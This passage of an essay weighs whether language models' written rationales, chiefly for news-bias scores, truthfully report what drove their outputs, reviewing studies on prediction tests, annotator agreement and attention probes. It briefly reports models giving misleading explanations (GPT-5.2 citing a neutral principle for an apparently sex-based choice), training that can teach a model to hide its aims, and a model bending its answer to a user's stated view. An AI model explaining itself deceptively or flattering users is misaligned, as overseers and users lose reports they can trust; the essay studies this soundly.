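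The 21.7% may well be too high. An annotator classified 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two agreed to within one level on 80% of them. But GPT-4o put ten papers at level 3 or 4 that the annotator put lower. Most of these used chains of thought as part of a method, for instance as a training signal, without claiming that they explained the model. If GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 papers at level 3 or 4, as in the full set, the annotator rejected nearly half of them. Barez and colleagues do not report how many papers GPT-4o wrongly put at the lower levels, and any such papers would partly offset this error. They added automated and manual checks for medicine, robots, and law and finance, so the medical figure is probably more reliable, although 35 papers is a small sample.

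GPT-4o also gave reasons for its labels, but the prompt's output format puts the level before the reasoning, so these are after-the-fact justifications. Barez and colleagues followed their own advice and checked the labels against a person's independent judgement instead of relying on the reasons.

### People misreport their reasons too

A human coder who gave the sentence a 28 might offer the same rationale as the model, and might also be wrong about what influenced the score. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that people often make this mistake. In one study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the interviewer asked.

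In another of their studies, which is closer to rating a text, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

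Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions from general ideas about what tends to cause what. They cite an experiment in which students judged a job applicant after reading a file with five details that the researchers varied, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The students' reports of what had influenced them correlated with the true effects at 0.94 for their judgments of her intelligence, but at −0.31 for how much they liked her. Other people, who had read only brief descriptions of the details, guessed the effects about as accurately as the students for both judgments.

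A correct report therefore does not prove that someone has observed their own reasoning. A model could likewise name the right words in a sentence only because it has read many discussions of loaded language.

Expert raters do a little better. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein of studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers stated how much weight they gave to each piece of evidence. Comparing these weights with the ones that best fitted the experts' actual judgements revealed serious discrepancies, but almost always some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the agreement to training, since these experts had learned rules for weighing the evidence and could repeat them. A media coder could likewise repeat the rules in a codebook, and a scorer could repeat detailed instructions.

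More recent evidence is more favourable to people's accounts of their own choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, described by nine attributes such as size or plot. Participants then stated how much each attribute had mattered to them. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did. So general ideas about what matters to people can't fully explain the participants' accuracy.

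These results don't overturn the stockings study, because participants reported on attributes that the researchers had listed for them. Someone can know that size mattered more than the kitchen and still be unaware that they favour whatever is on the right. Similarly, a coder might describe the effect of loaded words quite well but miss the effect of the outlet's name.

Barez and colleagues give three reasons why it is fair to demand more of models than of people. They argue that people in critical fields can cross-examine each other, using evidence such as official documents and licences, but often rely on models' chains of thought with no such check. This is true of much current practice, but it is not a lasting difference between people and models. A licence shows that a doctor is qualified but doesn't explain a particular diagnosis. Models are also easier to cross-examine in one respect,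 because a scorer can rate the same sentence under twenty outlet names with no memory of the earlier versions, which is impossible for a human coder.

They also argue that people don't normally learn to separate their real thoughts from what they say, while training can teach a model to hide its aims. The experiment by Baker and colleagues supports the claim about models, but the claim about people is weaker because many jobs reward reasons that sound good. Training can also improve a model's reports. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained language models to make choices using randomly generated weights, which the models could not have guessed from common sense. The models could report those weights, and further training improved their reports. How far this argument applies to a particular scorer therefore depends on how its developer trained it, which users of a commercial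 model often can't find out.

Their remaining reason is that researchers are free to inspect a model's internal activity, whereas inspecting a person's thoughts at will would be legally and morally unacceptable. That makes faithful explanation a reasonable goal for models, but the freedom to inspect them is often little help in practice. Someone who pays to use GPT-4o through OpenAI's service can't see its internal activity. Barez and colleagues say that even for researchers who can see a model's internal activity, the more detailed methods are expensive and scale poorly, and experts can find the results hard to interpret.

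*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that one tool for translating a model's internal activity into text is tested by whether that text can be used to reconstruct the activity. A description could pass this test without explaining why the model gave its answer.

Even if human coders misreport what influenced them, that doesn't make a model's rationale true. It is a reason to check the coders' accounts too. Several coders are also likely to have somewhat different biases, which partly cancel out when a researcher averages their scores, whereas a single model that marks down one outlet's articles may do so in every article it scores.

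## The case for using written reasons as an imperfect guide

People who take the middle position accept that rationales leave things out and are sometimes wrong, but they think a rationale can still carry information about a score. A rationale that mentions "reckless" and "gut" but omits the outlet's name may give part of the cause of the 28, and a reader who knows that part knows more about the scorer than a reader who has only the number. If Zaman and Srivastava are right to separate incomplete reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, many rationales could be useful in this way.

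There are two arguments for using written reasons as an imperfect guide. The first is that rationales are like the simplified models that scientists use. The second is that a rationale should be judged by how well it helps a reader predict the scorer's behavior.

### Simplified explanations in science

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends methods that explain one AI system with a second, simpler model. His main example is LIME, which makes small changes to an input, records how the original system's output changes, and fits a simple linear equation to the results. For a rejected loan application, LIME might show that the ratio of debt to income mattered most. Critics call such explanations rationalisations because the simpler model works quite differently from the original system and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher grants both points but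 denies that they rule out real understanding.

He argues that scientists routinely learn from false models. The ideal gas law treats a gas as molecules that do not interact. No such gas exists, but within known limits the law predicts pressure and volume well, and students who learn it understand gases better. A model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours departs further from reality by assuming an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove complications that would hide how sharing benefits each bat in the long run.

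Fleisher lists three signs that a falsehood is a helpful simplification and not a mistake. The falsehood makes the model simple enough to understand, shows which factors make no important difference, and draws attention to the pattern people want to know about. Since anyone can invent a simple false model, he adds that the model must meet ordinary scientific standards, such as predicting well.

Barez and colleagues cite Fleisher and accept that an idealised causal account can be enough, but they doubt that chains of thought usually provide one.

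A scorer's rationale also differs from LIME in ways that weaken the comparison. LIME fits its equation to the original system's behaviour, which makes some agreement likely, but nobody fits a rationale to the scorer's behaviour. A weight of zero in LIME also marks a feature as unimportant, whereas an outlet's name may still have affected the score if the rationale doesn't mention it. So Fleisher's argument shows that a rationale can help without being complete, but not that any particular rationale does help.

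Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a simplification that failed. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that let deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while deposits from farms travelled much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later dropped the assumption. Under the theory Sullivan applies, a simplification is acceptable only if what it distorts makes no difference to the result. A researcher can check this by removing everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and seeing whether the decision stays the same. If deleting the outlet's name changes the score from 28 to 40, the rationale should have mentioned the name.

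Sullivan also points out that physicists know where the gas law fails, while most people who read an explanation of an AI system don't know where it is false. How accurate an explanation has to be depends on its purpose. A probable reason may be good enough for finding faults in a system, but people affected by a decision may want the actual reason. Fleisher agrees about such cases. If a bank tells an applicant that low income led to the refusal, that needs to be true.

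### Judging a rationale by prediction

Researchers can test whether rationales predict well. They take texts that the scorer has already rated and edit each one, for example by replacing a loaded word or changing the outlet's name. Readers see the original text, its score and the edited text, and predict how the score will change. They do this without the rationale and then with it. The researchers run the scorer on the edited texts and count the correct predictions. If *A* is the share of predictions that are correct, the value of the rationales is:

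- gain = *A*(with rationale) − *A*(without rationale)

The readers can be people or other language models. The comparison is necessary because readers also draw on what they know about the world, a problem that *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises. For example, most people could guess without any rationale that removing an insult to a Republican governor makes a sentence look less liberal.

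In a hypothetical test, readers predict whether each of 100 edits will raise the score, lower it or leave it about the same. They get 60 right without the rationales and 72 right with them, a gain of 12 percentage points. Errors fall from 40 to 28, which is 30% of the possible improvement.

That gain could be the net result of 20 predictions that the rationales corrected and 8 that they made wrong. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, call reasoning "actively helpful" in the first case and "actively harmful" in the second. With these counts, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the true gain could be anything from 2 points to 22.

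The gain can also be negative. Suppose a second set of 100 edits changes only the outlet's name. Readers without the rationales suspect that the name matters and get 55 right. The rationales discuss only the wording, so readers who have them tend to predict no change and get 40 right, a gain of −15 points. A researcher who had edited only the wording would have reported the 12-point gain and missed this loss.

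The same test works for after-the-fact justifications, such as GPT-4o's explanations in the television-news study. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared explanations written after the answer with chains of thought written before it, using answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B. Both helped other language models predict these models' behaviour about equally well. So a rationale can help a reader predict a model's later answers even if it had no influence on the answer it explains.

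### How well explanations predict

The recent tests do not involve bias scores, but some come fairly close. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the questions were about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease or a person earns more than $50,000. Five language models predicted how the tested models would answer edited versions of the questions. The edited profiles came from the same datasets as the originals and differed from them in at most two features. The tested models' explanations made the predictions more accurate for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

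The team then replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations produced 35.9% of the possible improvement and the replacements produced 31.7%. The difference was smaller for the other four families. This gap suggests that models' explanations contain some information about their own decisions that other models' explanations lack, but most of the gain seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer. A rationale for the score of 28 might help readers only because it describes what usually makes a sentence sound liberal.

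Results also varied widely around the averages. Explanations produced 42.8% of the possible improvement on diabetes questions but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, which may be closer to bias scoring. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course, and its stated reason was the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The explanation gave a neutral principle for a choice that apparently depended on sex, which is a serious failure for anyone studying bias. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer.

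Hase and Potts used prediction to train models as well as to test them. In their main experiments, gpt-oss-120b answered questions with two options. Some prompts contained a cue, such as the user's own opinion. Another model read the chain of thought and predicted what gpt-oss-120b would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, gpt-oss-120b rewrote its reasoning up to ten times to make the prediction correct. The researchers then trained gpt-oss-120b to prefer reasoning that led to correct predictions.

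With planted cues, the training improved predictions by about 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the reading model went from detecting 12% of influential cues to detecting 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement was only about 2 points for more general edits, such as changing "most" to "least" in a question. On two of the four datasets with these edits, the improvement came from changes in the model's answers, not from more informative reasoning.

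The training carried over to new cues that favoured an answer, but had little effect on cues that counted against one. For Qwen3-235B, a score that combines detection with avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between planted cues and general edits. If developers trained a scorer to report the influence of outlet names, it might learn to report the influence of author names too, but its account of how it weighs wording would probably not improve.

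This training also does not aim to remove the influence. In one example, a user asks whether eating her husband's last doughnut was a big deal and says she thinks the answer is no. After training, gpt-oss-120b wrote that it would otherwise say yes but would adjust its answer to match her view. A bias scorer trained this way could keep marking down an outlet's articles while stating that it does so. That would still be an improvement, because a researcher could see the problem and remove the outlet label.

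*Would this change your answer?* suggests why some explanations fail to help. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a behaviour of another model. Three tools for reading that model's internal activity didn't improve Claude's predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. One tool's output included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A rationale such as "the text uses loaded words" has a similar weakness, because it doesn't link the words to the score. If the rationale were "the word 'reckless' lowered the score", a reader could use it to predict what removing the word would do.

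### Asking what would change the result

A researcher can also ask the model for an edit that would change its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and o3. The models predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. They then tried to edit each input so that their own prediction would flip, and the researchers checked in a fresh conversation whether it did.

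Without further instructions, the models' changes nearly always worked but were much larger than necessary. When o3 was asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of changes that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, models found an exact smallest change only 15% of the time. An editor who asked a scorer for the smallest rewrite that would raise a score from 28 to 50 might have similar trouble.

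Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, shows that a true reason can still be bad advice. In the study, 20 models wrote 141,750 explanations of why a request was refused. Fixed rules determined the decisions, and the models only explained them. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets over $100,000 and owned a home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B correctly cited the assets, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

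Leaving aside what the person is asking for, a refusal may have several sets of facts behind it, each enough on its own. Changing the facts that an explanation cites can reverse the decision only if the person can change at least one cited fact from every set. The family's assets and home were each enough for a refusal, but assets were the only cited fact the family could change, so the advice fails. In six of the seven rule systems, citing any single reason was not enough in at least 95% of the refusals where several reasons applied.

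The newest commercial models did much better than small ones. Their explanations could lead to approval in 92% to 99% of refusals that had several reasons. But an explanation counts as useful under this measure if any change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, even a change it does not suggest. Arunkumar V therefore asked three small models what the person should change and applied their advice exactly as written. The request was then approved in only 17% to 21% of cases.

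If "gut" alone were enough to produce the score of 28, a rationale that names only "reckless" would be the same kind of bad advice. Asking for every reason may help. In Arunkumar V's study, adding one sentence that asked for every applicable rule raised the share of useful explanations by 14 to 61 points for all 14 open-weight models that had room to improve, but most of the small models also cited more irrelevant facts. A bias scorer has no written rules to check its list of reasons against, so a researcher would have to test the reasons by editing the text, one at a time and in combination.

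### Four uses of a rationale

How accurate a rationale must be depends on how it is used. The least demanding use is to prompt a question, such as whether the instructions should treat "gut" as a loaded word. A rationale does not need to be faithful to be useful for this or for finding misread instructions.

Using rationales to choose a test requires them to be a little more informative. A researcher who can't test every word, label and topic might notice that the rationales keep mentioning criticism of Republicans, and swap the party names first. The rationales need only identify influential features somewhat better than the researcher could alone. Because a mistake wastes only one test, even a small average gain in prediction could justify using them. But researchers should not use rationales to decide which tests to skip, because the outlet's name is worth testing even if no rationale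 mentions it.

A researcher might also want to use rationales to support a finding, such as that loaded words lowered the scores of one outlet's articles. This requires evidence that the scorer's rationales predict how edits change its scores on this kind of article. The researcher should also remove the loaded words from a sample of the articles and check that the scores rise. Most of the support then comes from the edits, but the rationales give some reason to expect the same effect in the unedited articles.

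Certifying a scorer is the most demanding use. Suppose a company wants to assure its clients that outlet names do not affect its scores. Rationales could support this only if they mentioned the name every time it affected a score. Even a large average gain cannot show that they do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The company would do better to swap the outlet names and compare the scores.

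### Can a partly true account do more harm than none?

A reader who sees a convincing rationale may stop looking for the cause of a score, whereas a reader who sees only the score knows that the cause is unknown. Hong and Roth's experiment with 28 people gives this worry some support. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small study. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

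Some explanations seem to have misled people because they sounded relevant. Hong and Roth describe one that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to infer that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. They present this as a case where a persuasive detail led someone away from a correct prediction. Good writing is not a sign of a useful explanation either. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that rewriting the most influential evidence as fluent text improved predictions only very slightly.

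Supporters of the middle position can reply that the predictive standard already tests for this harm, since it compares readers who have the rationale with readers who don't. If readers do worse with the rationales, the researcher should withhold them. The researcher can also ask readers how sure they are and check whether their confidence rises faster than their accuracy. Sullivan's point about audiences suggests also stating next to each rationale what it leaves open, such as whether the outlet's name affected the score.

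This is a good reply for researchers, who can rerun the scorer and discover their mistakes. It is weaker for an editor who receives one score with one rationale and cannot rerun the scorer. That editor may be better off without the rationale unless the scorer's operators have tested its rationales on the kinds of changes an editor would make.

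## Does agreement with human reasons show that a rationale is true of the model?

Testing how well rationales predict a scorer's behaviour requires editing texts and rerunning the scorer on them. It is easier to ask people whether they accept a rationale, or to compare the words it cites with the words that annotators marked as biased. Most research on explaining bias detectors uses one of these two methods to evaluate explanations. Both measure plausibility, so their results are evidence of faithfulness only if plausible rationales also tend to be faithful.

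Annotators can accept a false rationale or reject a true one. They would accept the rationale for the score of 28 even if the outlet's name had produced the score. If the scorer had reacted to the words "rural hospitals" and this was given as the rationale, annotators would probably reject it even though it was true.

### Grading explanations of hate speech

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, combine human standards with a test of the model. They had seven language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, label posts as hateful or non-hateful and explain why. Their measure gives each explanation four marks between 0 and 1:

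- conclusion: 1 if the explanation states a verdict
- quotation: how much the quoted words affected the model
- target group: 1 if the explanation names a group on a list of protected groups and, for hateful posts, connects the group with the hateful content
- consistency: 1 if the verdict fits the quotation and target-group marks

The overall score is the average of the four. To get the quotation mark for a hateful verdict, software blanks out the quoted words and measures the change in the model's probability *p* that the post is hateful:

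- quotation = |*p*(original) − *p*(blanked)|

For a non-hateful verdict, the mark is 1 minus that change. An explanation that quotes nothing, or the whole post, gets 0. A hateful verdict counts as consistent if the mark for the quotation is at least 0.3 and the mark for the target group is 1.

One of the posts reads, "Calling white trash is an insult to styrofoam! The Klan is despicable." The dataset labels it non-hateful, but the explanation calls it hateful on the grounds that "white trash" is a slur against White people. The explanation gets the maximum score of 1.0. When Hu and Lee changed the quoted phrase to "white bubble", the quotation and consistency marks fell to 0 and the score fell to 0.5. The score also fell to 0.5 when they kept the phrase but removed the reference to White people.

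The 1.0 is evidence that the phrase "white trash" affected the model, which no comparison with human markings could provide. But it doesn't show why the phrase mattered. The model may have treated it as a slur against White people, which would match its explanation, or simply reacted to the word "trash". Blanking out the phrase could have the same effect either way. The 1.0 also doesn't show that the verdict is right. The writer condemns the Klan, so the dataset's annotators had some reason to call the post non-hateful.

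As written, the formulas also favour hateful verdicts. A non-hateful verdict counts as consistent only if the explanation names no protected group and has a quotation score below 0.3, so its total score can't exceed 0.75. Some of the published averages don't fit this rule, so the software may work differently from the formulas.

To compare the measure with human judgement, three annotators read 600 of GPT-4o's explanations and said whether each quoted relevant words that influenced the verdict. They could only guess at the influence, because they saw the post, the verdict and the explanation but not the effect of blanking out words. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters), was 0.758, or 0.783 with the automatic mark included as a fourth rater. So for GPT-4o, the quotations that looked influential usually passed the automatic test. This is some evidence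 that plausibility and faithfulness go together when a post contains obviously offensive words.

The link looks weaker for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. On HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test posts, it gave the right verdict 85.3% of the time, against 92.2% for GPT-4o, and its average target-group mark was 0.807, against 0.889. The gap was much larger in the average mark for quotations, which was 0.156 for Mistral and 0.813 for GPT-4o. Checking only the verdicts and the groups would have missed most of the difference between the models, though some of Mistral's explanations may have got 0 for quoting nothing or everything.

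Hu and Lee also looked at cases where a model's verdict differed from the dataset's label. Annotators sided with the model 74.8% of the time when its explanation scored above 0.5, and with the dataset 77.3% of the time when it scored 0.5 or less. High scores may therefore help find doubtful labels. But the annotators saw the explanation when they judged the post, so a persuasive one could have swayed them, as probably happened with article types in the Media Bias Detector.

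### How far trained annotators agree

To compare a model's rationales with human reasons for judging news wording biased, researchers often use BABE ("Bias Annotations By Experts"), a dataset that Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) describe in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*. It contains 3,700 sentences from 14 US news outlets of the left, centre and right. Five annotators marked any biased words in each sentence and then labelled the whole sentence biased or not.

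The "experts" were master's students with at least six months' experience in the field. For their first three weeks they met weekly to discuss their labels, and the team kept a label only if the annotator could give reasons for it. Even so, their agreement on whether a sentence was biased was only 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha. This measure compares the disagreement researchers observe, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement they would expect by chance, *D*ₑ:

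- α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means chance-level agreement. If annotators call about half of the sentences biased, two of them labelling at random would disagree on about 50% of sentences. An alpha of 0.40 then means that two annotators disagree on about 30%.

Untrained online workers agreed with one another less, with an alpha of 0.21 on 1,700 of the same sentences, against 0.39 for eight of the trained annotators. By majority vote, the online workers labelled 60% of the sentences biased and the trained annotators labelled 44%. The final list of biased words contained 3,283 words for the online workers and 1,530 for the trained annotators, although the two lists used different rules for combining people's marks. An explanation could therefore look much better or worse depending on which group's marks it was compared with.

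### Eight classifiers and the words that experts marked

In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used BABE to compare plausibility with a measure of what happens inside a model. They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who tested hints on reasoning models. They trained small ("base") and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two older kinds of language model, to label sentences as biased or unbiased, using a balanced set of 2,762 of BABE's 3,700 sentences.

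The "explanation" for these classifiers is a number for each word, calculated from the model's internal activity, rather than a written reason. The study therefore can't show whether a scorer's written rationale is faithful, but it bears on the more general question of whether an explanation that matches people's reasons is more likely to be true of the model.

The word scores come from attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each part of the text contributes to its representation of another part. BERT and RoBERTa place a marker at the start of the sentence, whose representation feeds the final label. Chen and colleagues trained each model once in the standard way and once with an added penalty if the marker's attention to the words differed from the experts' markings:

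- *L* = *L*(label) + 0.5 × (1/*N*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²

Here *L*(label) is the usual penalty for wrong labels, *N* is the number of tokens, *a*ᵢ is the attention to token *i*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *r*ᵢ is 1 if experts marked the token and 0 otherwise.

The measure of plausibility was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen marked word has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked word in the same sentence. Random scores average 0.5, and a perfect match gives 1. Suppose annotators marked "reckless" and "gut" in the invented sentence, which has seven other words. That makes 14 pairs of a marked and an unmarked word. If "reckless" outscores all seven and "gut" outscores four, the AUROC is 11/14, or 0.79.

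For what they call mechanistic faithfulness, Chen and colleagues looked at attention heads, the units within each layer that carry out attention. They made a copy of each sentence with the expert-marked words blanked out and found the 30 heads that mattered most to the difference between the original and the copy. They also trained a simple probe to estimate from the model's final representation how likely a sentence was to be biased. Let *G* be the gap between the probe's average estimates for biased and unbiased sentences. The researchers measured it in three conditions:

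- *G*(full): the original sentences
- *G*(only): the blanked sentences, with the 30 heads' original activity restored
- *G*(without): the original sentences, with the 30 heads' activity replaced by that from the blanked copies

They then calculated two measures:

- retention = *G*(only) / |*G*(full)|
- rescue = *G*(only) − *G*(without)

Retention is the share of the gap that the 30 heads restore on their own. Rescue is the gap when only those heads are restored minus the gap when they are disabled. For standard BERT-base, *G*(full) was 0.306, *G*(only) was 0.173 and *G*(without) was 0.083, so retention was 0.57 and rescue was 0.09.

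The table gives the results for both kinds of training. F1 measures how well the labels match the experts' and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The AUROC figures are for attention weighted by its effect on the output, which matched the experts best in all eight cases.

| Classifier | Training | F1 | AUROC | Retention | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | standard | 0.829 | 0.583 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
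| BERT-base | with expert words | 0.805 | 0.566 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| BERT-large | standard | 0.812 | 0.621 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| BERT-large | with expert words | 0.809 | 0.535 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| RoBERTa-base | standard | 0.843 | 0.687 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa-base | with expert words | 0.831 | 0.674 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa-large | standard | 0.849 | 0.620 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa-large | with expert words | 0.863 | 0.661 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

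The classifiers agreed with experts much more on the labels than on the words. The extra training was meant to improve agreement on the words, but by this measure it did so only for RoBERTa-large. The two unweighted attention measures stayed close to chance throughout, between 0.426 and 0.575.

Chen and colleagues found no consistent relationship between AUROC and retention, and concluded that plausibility and faithfulness are separate qualities. The conclusion is reasonable, but this evidence for it is weak. There are only eight cases, and the highest retention, 0.92, comes from a model whose *G*(full) was just 0.016. The probe barely separated biased sentences from unbiased ones in that model, although the classifier itself labelled them well, so the 30 heads had almost nothing to restore.

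Retention measures whether the effect of the expert-marked words runs through a few heads or many. It also doesn't measure faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation correctly reports what caused the output. A model could spread that effect over hundreds of heads and still have word scores that correctly identify the words that mattered. The table shows more clearly that a classifier can reach the experts' verdict without its word scores closely matching the experts' reasons.

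### Extracts that a legal expert rejected

People can also disagree with an explanation that does well on tests of faithfulness. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. The model had an F1 of 0.77 and, like the news classifiers, produces no written reasons.

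Two methods picked out passages to explain the model's predictions. MaRC looks for short, connected passages that are enough to preserve the prediction and whose removal weakens it. ISR tries several ways of scoring words and keeps the one whose chosen passages affect the prediction most. MaRC scored 0.61 for how well its passages preserved the prediction and 0.78 for how much removing them weakened it (higher is better), compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen passages. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, so only its second score was clearly better than that of random passages.

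One legal expert then read the passages from ten cases in which the court had found a violation, and judged whether each set supported that finding and was sufficient to reach it. MaRC's passages failed on both counts in seven cases and ISR's in nine. Many were fragments, such as "stated that, based", or pieces of dates. A second expert had chosen passages from the same cases, mostly whole paragraphs or long parts of them, and the first expert found these far more sufficient. They totaled 3,959 tokens, compared with 5,183 for MaRC's, so MaRC didn't fail for lack of text.

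One explanation is that the classifier relies on text that has little to do with the law. If so, the expert was right to find its reasons bad, and a rationale full of sound legal argument would have been false. Another is that the faithfulness tests scored the passages too highly. A further test, which removed words and retrained the classifier, ranked ISR above MaRC, the opposite of the first two results. With only ten cases and one expert, the study can't determine which explanation is right, but it shows why a faithfulness score can't replace an expert's approval, or the reverse.

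### Whether a model's reasons fit together

Some researchers avoid human reference reasons by checking whether a model's reasons are consistent with one another. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, tested Ministral-8B and three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, all of which, unlike the classifiers, wrote reasons. Each model first classified a text as toxic or not and listed reasons that were meant to be enough, taken together, to support the verdict. In separate conversations, the researchers gave the model the text, the verdict and some or all of the reasons, and asked whether more were needed.

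Under their standard, the right answer is no when the model sees the full list of reasons. For a toxic text, the answer should also be no when the model sees only one reason, because a single serious fault is enough to make a text toxic. For a non-toxic text, they removed one reason at a time, and the answer should then be yes, because every possible source of toxicity has to be ruled out.

Llama-70B did well when given the full list of reasons. When asked whether the text itself supplied any further reason that was needed, it answered no in 89% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Llama-8B answered no in 46% to 62% of cases, and Ministral almost never did. When given a single reason for a toxic verdict, Llama-70B rated it sufficient in only 8% to 30% of cases, compared with 73% to 81% for Llama-8B, at most 3% for Llama-3B and 0% for Ministral. The two weakest models often repeated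 that the text was toxic instead of answering the question.

Even Llama-8B's answers were less consistent than those percentages suggest, because it often called a reason sufficient and then added others. The researchers' score for this test takes that into account:

- reason sufficiency = *w* × *C* × (1 − *I*)

The weight *w* is 1 if the model rates the reason sufficient, 0.5 if doubtful and 0.1 if insufficient. *C* is the model's confidence in that rating, calculated from its word probabilities. *I* is higher when the model adds, with high confidence, reasons that differ from its original ones. Llama-8B averaged about 0.36 out of 1.

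Some of these failures may come from the standard rather than the models. In one case, Llama-8B labeled a text toxic on the grounds that the text denied Muslims a basic right. When given only that reason, it answered that another was needed and cited the text's comparison of Muslims with Nazis. This counts as inconsistent under the standard, but many people would think it natural to mention the second fault when asked. The rule that one reason is enough also suits a yes-or-no verdict better than a graded score, where "reckless" might lower the score to 40 and "gut" might lower it further to 28.

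The models were also not told that the reasons they were checking were their own, so the results are better evidence of how they judge arguments than of how they reached the first verdict. Mothilal and colleagues accept that consistency may not be enough for faithfulness, since a model's internal process can differ from what its explanations suggest. For example, if the outlet's name determined a scorer's results but the scorer always attributed them to loaded words, its explanations would be consistent but false.

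### When people disagree about what is biased

A rationale may differ from the human reference because it is unfaithful, because the model has unusual standards, or because the annotators were split. BABE counts a word as biased if at least two of the five annotators marked it, so a rationale can lose credit for leaving out a word that three of the five didn't mark. Mothilal and colleagues similarly argue that human annotations can't serve as a gold standard for toxicity, because people understand toxicity in different ways and often can't express what is wrong with a text by pointing to particular words.

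More agreement among annotators would make the reference more stable, but it wouldn't make it evidence about the model. If five people all mark "reckless", a researcher learns how they read the sentence, but their marks can't show whether that word affected the model's score. And if annotators can only mark words in the sentence, they can't mark the outlet's name, even if it affected the score.

Supporters of plausibility can reply that people need more from a rationale than faithfulness. Mothilal and colleagues note that a copy of a model's weights would be a completely faithful explanation but useless to a reader. Someone whose post a platform has removed needs a reason they can understand and compare with the platform's rules. They can't dispute a reason that consists only of the words "stated that, based".

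This is a good argument for measuring plausibility, if researchers present the results as evidence about whether a score is defensible. Reporting how many annotators accept each reason, and not just whether the reason matches a combined list, would help show this. An editor who learns that two of five trained readers consider "gut" biased knows that the score of 28 is open to challenge.

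## Do the features a rationale names move the score?

A researcher can use counterfactual edits to test whether "reckless" and "gut" produced the score of 28, which annotators' approval can't show. Each edit changes one feature of a text and keeps the rest fixed, so any change in the score shows that feature's effect.

### Editing a sentence and scoring it again

The researcher first lists the features that the rationale gives as reasons, then adds the outlet's name, which the rationale leaves out. Software can misidentify the stated reasons. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) tests explanations by inserting an adjective or adverb into a text and searching the explanation for that word. The search misses synonyms, and it finds the word even in an explanation that calls it irrelevant.

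Next, the researcher changes one feature at a time. One version of the invented sentence keeps the outlet's name but neutralises the loaded words:

> The Republican governor's new scheme will cut funding for rural hospitals.

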